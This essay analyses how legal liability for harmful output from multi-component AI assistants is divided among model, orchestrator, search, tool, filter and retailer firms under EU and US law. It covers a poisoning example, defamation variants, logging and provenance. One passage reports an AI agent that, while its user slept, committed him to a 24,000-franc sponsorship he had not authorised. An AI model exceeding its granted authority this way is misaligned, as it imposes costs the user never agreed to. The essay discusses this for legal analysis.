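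A web page's author is not a component manufacturer, because the page is information and the dispenser's manufacturer neither chose it nor consented to it. But a court would probably find the dispenser's design defective, because it let unchecked text from the open web set the dose of a dangerous medicine. The author's mistake would not reduce the patient's claim. The manufacturer could argue in its defence that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but web pages are well known to contain errors, and models are well known to repeat them.

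The search service is probably a component, because the manufacturer built it in. If the service returned the page accurately, the search firm has a good defence, since the manufacturer decided to use search results for dosing. When Article 25(4) applies, the manufacturer will need a written agreement with the search firm, but not with every website the service finds.

Product liability depends on whether the dispenser was safe, regardless of who wrote the statement. Showing that the dispenser repeated the page faithfully therefore does not help its manufacturer, though it might in a defamation case.

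The manufacturer has its best defence if the error came from a tool that the daughter added, such as a medication planner connected through the Model Context Protocol. Allowing the connection does not count as consent, so the planner is outside the manufacturer's control, and the manufacturer is not automatically liable for its defects. The planner is a product in its own right, so the patient can sue its maker, unless a volunteer published it as open-source software outside any commercial activity. The manufacturer's position would be much weaker if it had advertised the planner as one of the dispenser's features.

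Even without consent, a court could find the dispenser defective. A manufacturer that opens its device to outside tools can foresee that one of them will return a wrong dose. A fixed rule against releasing methotrexate daily without a pharmacist's approval would have prevented the poisoning, whatever the source of the error. If a court considers the lack of such a rule a defect, the manufacturer is liable for the full loss, together with the planner's maker. The daughter's choice of planner would probably count as a third party's act, so it would not reduce her mother's claim.

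The daughter does not become a manufacturer, because she did not supply the dispenser as a business. A home-care company that connected the planner to its clients' dispensers might become one if the change was substantial. The company could also become the provider under the AI Act.

The patient may know only that the dispenser released the wrong tablets. She has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence such as the database's reply, the retrieved page and the log of the tool call. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes the dispenser was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the dispenser lacked logs that the law required, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Reed Smith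 notes that Finland and Sweden plan to replace "excessively difficult" with less demanding wording, which the directive may not allow.

The manufacturer needs the tool-call log too, to show that the wrong interval came from the daughter's planner and not from its own database.

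## Criteria for locating responsibility, tested on one example

Product liability law does not cover harm to reputation, so the supplier accused of fraud in the purchasing assistant's output cannot claim all its losses from one manufacturer, as the patient poisoned by her tablet dispenser usually can. The supplier has to find the right defendant among six companies: the retailer and the firms behind the model, the orchestrator, the search service, the register tool and the filter. Courts have decided similar disputes by looking at where the content came from, whether someone changed it, who selected it, who controlled its distribution, who knew about it, or who the audience thought was speaking.

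The table shows what decides the outcome under the main rulings and laws, and which parts of an AI system each test can sort.

| Case or law | What decides | Parts it sorts well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Netcom*, *Cablevision* | Whose act made the copy | Gateways, short-lived buffers | Caches and indexes whose software picks the text |
| Section 512 | Selection, change and storage time | Gateways, links | Generated text |
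| *Henderson*, *Bouck* (section 230) | Origin of the unlawful element | Quotations, invented claims, altered records | Faithful paraphrases |
| *Coyote System* | Control over distribution | Ranking software, passive tool servers | How much ranking amounts to control |
| *AGCOM* | Knowledge gained from a review | Search firms that vet their sources | One false page on a vetted site |
| Munich Regional Court I | Whose voice, and whether the sources contain the claim | Finished answers | Answers that several firms produce |
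| *Like Company* opinion | Reused wording, and precautions against it | Copied passages | Search and writing by different firms |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Whose computer made the visit | Browser agents, tool calls | Careless design |
| *Moffatt* | Whose website gave the answer | The deployer | The suppliers behind it |
| *Mobley* | Who took over a delegated task | Specialised tools | General-purpose models |
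| Product Liability Directive | Who built in or consented to the component | Built-in databases, outside tools | Harm to reputation, purely financial loss |

### Where the tests conflict

American and European law conflict most clearly over the selection of pages. When the search firm's software picks five pages for the model to read, most American courts would treat the choice as publishing, and the firm would keep its section 230 immunity. Under *Coyote System*, a European court could treat the same choice as control over the pages and refuse the firm the hosting exemption.

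A court can infer little about responsibility from the fact that a process is automatic until it knows what the process decides. It helped Netcom that its software copied every message without human involvement. In *Coyote System*, by contrast, the Court of Justice held that a company can control information "even if it does not become aware of that information", in a passage quoted in Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour*. The two rulings can be reconciled because Netcom's software made no choices, while Coyote's decided which reports drivers would see.

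The effect of a complaint also depends on the jurisdiction and the type of claim. A search firm that ignores the supplier's well-founded complaint about a false page is still immune from a defamation claim in the United States, but a European host would lose its exemption from liability. Under American copyright law, a company that knows of infringement and does nothing can lose a safe harbour, but since *Cox* that knowledge alone does not make it liable for its customers' infringement.

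### Six questions in order of use

The following six questions combine the tests above, though no court or statute uses them together. They are meant to identify which companies a claim should involve before anyone argues about exemptions and defences.

1. Who supplied the element that made the output harmful? This may be a single false sentence, copied paragraph or wrong quantity in an otherwise acceptable answer.
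2. Did anyone change its meaning on the way? A true record becomes a false accusation if a company deletes the outcome or attaches the record to someone else.
3. Who selected the source or tool, and in whose interest? Choosing pages for their relevance counts for little. Favouring a business partner's pages counts for more.
4. Who could have corrected or stopped it? A company should answer only for errors that it could have found at a reasonable cost with the information it had.
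5. In whose name did the user receive it? A court can order the company named on the page to take an answer down, even if another firm made the error.
6. Who knew about the problem, and what did they do? A company that did nothing wrong on Monday may be at fault by Friday if it ignores good evidence.

Origin and change come first because they identify the company that introduced the harm, even if its name barely appeared. Together with the name on the page, they help show whose statement it was. Selection matters mainly for the European exemptions, while knowledge and the ability to stop the harm are relevant to fault.

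"The AI chose the tool" can describe several arrangements, so the phrase doesn't settle who made the selection. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) describes three. In the first, an agent picks a tool from a list itself. In the second, it deals with agents run by software providers, each of which picks among its own provider's tools. In the third, an orchestrator divides the work among specialised agents, such as a planner and a verifier, that other companies supply. If the register firm's own agent decided which of its databases to search, that choice belongs to the register firm, even though the orchestrator firm chose to deal with it.

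There is an economic reason to ask who could have stopped the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, under which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several companies can each reduce it, exempting one gives that company too little reason to invest in safety. The book argues that, at present, a supervisor who approves the final action risks liability, but the firm whose retrieval or memory software produced the error does not.

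Whether a company can prevent an error depends on the kind of error. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects the model to particular tools. But the developer is better placed than its customers to stop the model from reproducing sensitive training data.

### A false page, quoted with attribution

In each of the following five variants, a customer asks about the supplier and reads something that wrongly suggests the supplier committed fraud. The supplier wants to stop the statement and be compensated for lost orders. The European example is German law, because EU law mostly settles the exemptions and leaves liability for defamation to national courts.

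In the first variant, a newspaper falsely reports that a court convicted the supplier. The assistant quotes the statement and names the newspaper.

The newspaper supplied the false statement and nobody changed it, so the newspaper should answer for it. American law would probably hold no one else liable, because section 230 would protect all six companies even after a complaint. In Germany, the attribution is a good argument that the claim is the newspaper's and not the retailer's. But once the supplier sends the retailer proof that it has no convictions, a court could order the retailer to stop repeating the sentence. The search firm would also have to act if the proof made the violation obvious.

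Selection matters more if the page was a poor source. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, warns that the engines' opaque selection lets AI-generated pages with false information compete with accurate ones. If the accusation comes from an anonymous site full of generated text, the supplier may find nobody to sue in the United States, because section 230 applies even if the original author cannot be traced. A European court could look at why the search firm ranked the site so highly. If the site shares revenue with the firm, the firm would struggle to argue that it was neutral.

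### Two companies confused by the model

Now the newspaper correctly reports that another company with a similar name was convicted. In its answer to the customer, the model writes that the supplier was convicted and links to the article.

The model introduced the false element, so the model firm and the retailer are the natural defendants. Munich Regional Court I held Google responsible for a similar mistake because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and was the only party able to influence its algorithms. Here, the retailer introduced the assistant and offers it to customers, but only the model firm can change the model, so the court's reasons don't all apply to the same company. The court also called Google the "provider" in the AI Act's sense, which covers a company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. That may describe the retailer.

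A German court should be able to order the retailer to stop giving the answer, since the retailer can withdraw it and the supplier need not prove fault. Compensation should depend on who was careless. The supplier may have a stronger claim against the orchestrator firm than against the model firm if the orchestrator's software already held the supplier's registration number and could have required a match before the assistant reported a conviction.

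In the United States, the model firm should have no immunity, because nobody else made the accusation. The retailer could argue that it only used another company's service and that the model firm provided the statement. If a court accepted this, the supplier would have to sue the model firm and prove at least negligence. The supplier would struggle to show that the model firm should have prevented this particular confusion, so it might win an order in Germany but recover nothing in the United States.

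### The wrong record from the register tool

The assistant sends the supplier's name to the register tool. The tool returns the record of a different company, which does have a fraud conviction, and the model summarises that record accurately.

The record is accurate, but it concerns the wrong company. The harm comes from the match, which the register firm's software made. The Kiel court held a website operator responsible for the same kind of error, but that operator had published the profile itself, while the register firm sent its record only to the orchestrator's software. The firm could therefore argue that it never communicated an accusation to anyone, and the supplier could reply that the firm knew its records would reach customers.

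Under American law, the supplier could end up with no compensation. The other companies can argue that the false match came from the register firm, and section 230 would protect them if courts extend it to faithful summaries. The register firm might also escape liability because it published nothing. In Germany, the supplier could seek an order against the retailer, which presented the accusation without attributing it to anyone. If the retailer also has to pay compensation, it may be able to recover the money from the register firm under their contract.

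The request to the tool matters as much as the reply. If the orchestrator held the supplier's registration number but the assistant sent only a common name, the register firm can fairly say it received too little information. If the tool returned three matches and the model picked the wrong one, the error is the model's, as in the previous variant.

### A stored answer after a correction

On Monday the newspaper withdraws its false report about the supplier. On Wednesday a customer asks about the supplier, and the orchestrator firm's semantic cache returns an answer the model generated on Sunday.

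The newspaper supplied the error but has corrected it. After Monday, the accusation reaches customers only because of the cache, so the orchestrator firm should answer for the later copies. An American court might disagree, because the accusation still originated with the newspaper, and under *Zeran* a failure to remove someone else's statement does not end the immunity. The firm's immunity is less certain if the stored answer is the model's paraphrase instead of a quotation.

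The European caching exemption would probably not apply, since it covers copies for people who request the same information and requires the cache to follow recognised rules on updating. A German court could order the retailer to stop showing the answer. Whether the supplier gets compensation may depend on who knew of the correction. A complaint sent to the retailer may never reach the orchestrator firm, so the two firms should agree in their contract who passes it on and how quickly.

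Deleting one stored answer may not be enough, just as the case against Google in Munich did not end when the disputed overviews disappeared. A semantic cache may hold several answers based on the same article, each saved for a differently worded question. The orchestrator firm can reliably remove them only if it recorded which sources each answer used.

### A filter that removes "acquitted"

In the last variant, the retailer has set the filter to delete "acquitted" from the register's entry, so the customer reads only about the fraud charge.

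The register firm supplied an accurate record and the retailer's rule changed its meaning, so the retailer should be held responsible. American and European law are closest in this case. Section 230 should not protect a company that removed the word that cleared the supplier, and the European exemptions do not fit a company that rewrites a record before showing it. Fault still matters for compensation, but it would be easy to prove, because testing the rule on one acquittal would have revealed the problem.

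If the filter firm offered the word list as a ready-made setting, it should share responsibility. The setting could misrepresent acquittals for every customer that switches it on, and the filter firm is in the best position to correct it for all of them.

### The records that tell the variants apart

The customer may read nearly the same sentence in several of these variants. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it may be technically impossible to trace a harmful outcome to one model, tool or orchestration decision. That is true of some failures, but these five errors differ in the text that one part passed to the next. If someone kept that text, a court does not have to understand what happened inside the model. It would need:

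- the extracts that the model received, with their web addresses and the time of retrieval
- each tool call, with the full reply and any other matches that the tool found
- a note of whether the answer came from a cache, when the model wrote it and which sources it used
- the text before and after each filter, with the rule that changed it
- the instructions and settings in force, and which company chose them
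- complaints and corrections, with the time each company received them

The extracts show whether the error came from the newspaper or the model. The tool's reply shows whether the model or the register firm picked the wrong company. The dates show whether an outdated accusation came from the semantic cache or from an old copy of the page in the search index, which a different firm maintains.

No single company is likely to hold all the records. The register firm may have the query, while the orchestrator firm has the conversation and the retailer has the complaint. If every company attached the same reference number to its part of a request, a court could put the records together.

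The supplier also has to trust the records. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents record their decisions in an append-only log. Each entry would carry a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry would break the chain. The paper also proposes tying each agent's identity to its legal owner. Both measures are meant for future markets in which many agents deal with one another, but they would help the supplier too. But an unbroken chain cannot show that an entry was complete or accurate when the software wrote it.

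Such logs contain customers' questions and information about other people, so keeping them all forever would create a privacy problem and may breach the GDPR. A reasonable compromise is to delete most records after a fixed period but keep those related to a complaint.

### Who should bear the burden when records are missing

The present rules differ by type of legal claim. A company can lose its section 230 defence if it no longer has the extracts. In the Munich case, the judges noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the damaging statements at all. The presumptions in EU product liability law would not help the supplier, because that law does not cover its loss.

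An American claimant who has to prove negligence gets less help. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell the jury to assume that a lost electronic record was unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. The rule covers only records that the company had a duty to preserve because it expected a lawsuit. A company that deletes its logs each night may therefore face no penalty if the supplier complains a week later.

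*Acting with AI*, a proposal for American tort law, would go further. Missing or selective logs would count as evidence of a defective design, and a court could infer that the missing records were unfavorable to the company that controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to that company. This is a good rule if courts apply it only to facts the missing records would have shown. If the orchestrator firm did not keep the tool's reply, a court could presume that the reply was correct and that the error arose later, in that firm's part of the system. The supplier should still have to prove its lost orders, because no log would have shown them.

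The retailer, rather than the supplier, should bear the uncertainty created when the register firm deleted its own log. The retailer could have demanded access to that log in its contract, and the supplier had no such opportunity. But the retailer should not automatically lose because of the deletion.

### Interaction-based liability

*Acting with AI* also offers its own way of allocating responsibility, based on how the harmful step relates to what the user asked for. Its author, Yiheng Yao, distinguishes pure tool use, where a person controls every step, from joint planning, where the person and the agent divide the work, and from "autonomous drift", where the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. A court would classify the particular harmful step by checking the log for four things:

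- whether a person set an overall goal
- whether a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step
- whether the step was within the agent's permissions
- whether the agent did something irreversible, legally significant, harmful to outsiders or otherwise high-risk without asking for confirmation

Yao applies this to an incident that *The New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not afford that, and ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. Heyneman had authorised the goal but not the sponsorship. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client chooses the result but not the methods and is generally not liable for those methods. The companies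 that let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or confirmation may therefore be responsible, although a user who knowingly gave it unlimited authority to pay would share the fault.

This works well for purchases, where the main dispute is between a user and the company behind the agent, but it helps less with the supplier's claim. In all five variants, the customer set a goal and the assistant took a connected series of steps to answer the question. The four checks compare the agent's conduct with the user's request, not one component with another, so they would not distinguish the register firm's mistake from the orchestrator firm's outdated cache.

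Requiring confirmation does not solve this either, because the customer who asked about the supplier cannot consent to a false accusation on the supplier's behalf. Yao recognises the danger to outsiders and argues that a system should not publish factual claims about people without meaningful review, but a customer is poorly placed to check a conviction that only the register can confirm. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court outcomes, and that users may start approving confirmation requests out of habit.

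### Measuring each company's contribution

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, focus on the components. Provenance here means a record of how each part contributed to an outcome. They define the causal contribution of a party *p* to a harm *ω* as:

κ(*p*, *ω*, *τ*) = Pr[*ω* | *τ*] − Pr[*ω* | *τ*₋ₚ]

*τ* is the sequence of steps the system took, and *τ*₋ₚ is the same sequence with *p*'s decisions removed or neutralised. The formula gives how much *p*'s decisions changed the probability of the harm. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to this number if a reasonable company in its position could have foreseen the harm, and zero if not. Any remaining responsibility falls on institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not.

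In the filter variant, an expert could replay the customer's question 100 times with the retailer's deletion rule and 100 times without it. If the misleading entry appears 90 times with the rule and twice without it, the retailer's contribution is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. The register firm's contribution is also high, because without the firm's record the customer would have read nothing about a charge. But the firm had no reason to expect anyone to delete the outcome, so its share is zero. The six questions lead to the same result.

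The formula fails when two causes would each have been enough on their own. If two newspapers print the same false report and the model reads both, removing either one changes nothing, so the formula gives each a contribution of zero even though both printed it. Courts have long avoided this result by treating each sufficient cause as a cause. The formula also does not account for how careful a company was, and it gives only the ratio between the companies' shares, not how much is left for the institutions.

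Hu and colleagues describe the contribution as a theoretical anchor that investigators can only approximate. Their preliminary experiments used software that monitors agents' runs for signs of failure. On web-browsing tasks, for example, it gave a failure risk of 0.51 to runs with a badly aimed search query, which typically appeared a quarter of the way through. Hu and colleagues attribute that problem to the developer who failed to limit the search. The experiments support the early warning much better than the attribution, because predicting that a task will fail does not show which company caused the failure.

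They also expect the objection that keeping such records costs money and favours large companies, and answer that a lack of trust holds back AI agents more than that cost does. This may be true of the industry as a whole, but it does not help a small tool maker that has to pay for the logging. The burden would be lighter if small firms had to record only what their own component received and returned.

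### Promises between components

Burgess starts from the principle that a component can promise only its own behaviour. The register firm can promise to return a record, but not that the assistant's answer will be true. The company that receives the record is responsible for accepting it, and can protect itself by asking several providers.

This helps with the wrong-record variant because it focuses on what the register firm promised. If the register firm promised only the closest match to a name, the orchestrator firm was wrong to treat the result as a certain identification. If the register firm promised the record for a particular registration number and returned a different one, it broke its promise. Companies could prevent many disputes by writing such promises into their tool descriptions and contracts.

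Burgess's approach is less useful for the injured supplier, which received no promise from anyone. Like an indemnity, a promise between companies can divide the cost of a claim but should not defeat the claim. Under this approach, a provider has usually done enough if it tries its best to keep the promise it advertised. A register firm could then reduce its responsibility by promising very little, even if it knew that its customers relied on it to identify companies correctly.

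### Whether control is only a matter of degree

One objection to the six questions is that control has no natural threshold. Every search service ranks pages, and every orchestrator leaves something out. Lawyers already disagree about how much ranking is too much under *Coyote System*. Matheson and De Bandt would ask whether the algorithm serves the operator's own interest, but nearly every ranking system does in some way.

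The objection is correct about selection, so selection should rarely decide a case alone. In four of the five variants, a court can identify the step that produced the misleading answer without measuring anyone's control: the model confused two companies, the tool returned the wrong record, the cache kept an old answer, or the filter deleted a word. Selection is a main issue only in the variant with the quoted newspaper report. There, a court could look for specific facts, such as a payment for ranking or a rule that hid the correction.

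Changes of meaning can also be a matter of degree. "Charged with fraud" and "involved in a fraud case" are close, but some readers will take the second phrase as a finding of guilt. Courts already handle such differences in defamation cases by considering how an ordinary reader would understand the words. But the questions do not resolve the uncertainty about the European exemptions, because those do depend on control.

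### Whether the visible deployer will carry everything

The retailer's name is on the page, so the supplier will usually sue it first. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Their contracts may also cap what they can recover. The fifth question risks overwhelming the others in practice.

An order to stop a statement is much less burdensome than an award of damages. The retailer can withdraw an answer about the supplier no matter who caused the error, so it is fair to make it do so. Liability for compensation should depend on who introduced the harmful element, who changed the meaning and who failed to prevent the harm, and it will often fall on another company. If the retailer always paid, the firms that design retrieval software and caches would have the weak incentive that *Data Governance for Generative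 and Agentic AI* describes.

This only works if the supplier can identify and sue those firms. The supplier may be able to identify only the retailer, and may have to prove negligence separately against each of the others. One solution would be to spare a careful retailer from paying damages if it promptly hands over its records and names the firm whose component failed. Similarly, under EU product liability law, when no manufacturer or importer within the EU can be identified, a distributor such as a shop becomes liable if it does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. The exemption would not, and should not, protect a retailer that chose the deletion rule itself.

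### Whether responsibility for sources will discourage retrieval

Companies connect models to documents partly because models make fewer mistakes when they have a text to work from. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) says researchers from Facebook, University College London and New York University proposed retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, and concludes that it partly avoids the models' problems. Dow Jones alleges that Perplexity's system still makes things up. If the retailer were liable for every error in a source, it might switch retrieval off and let the model answer from its training, which would probably produce more false accusations.

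The six questions should have the opposite effect. If an assistant quotes a named newspaper, its operator has a good defence because the operator can show who supplied the error, which would not be possible if the model had answered from its training. The objection is much stronger against the broad reading of the Munich ruling, under which any paraphrase makes the operator responsible for the truth of the original.

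Munich Regional Court I considered a related argument and found that Google had not shown that liability for its own AI statements would make it impossible to use AI in search. That is a reasonable answer for invented claims, but it does not show that companies would keep retrieving the same range of sources if they also had to guarantee that each one was accurate. They might use only large newspapers, which rarely write about small suppliers.

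Making the retailer responsible after a complaint creates a smaller version of the same problem. A supplier that was convicted could complain, and a cautious retailer might delete the true report to avoid a dispute. The retailer should therefore have to act on evidence, such as a court document or a corrected article, but not on a bare denial.
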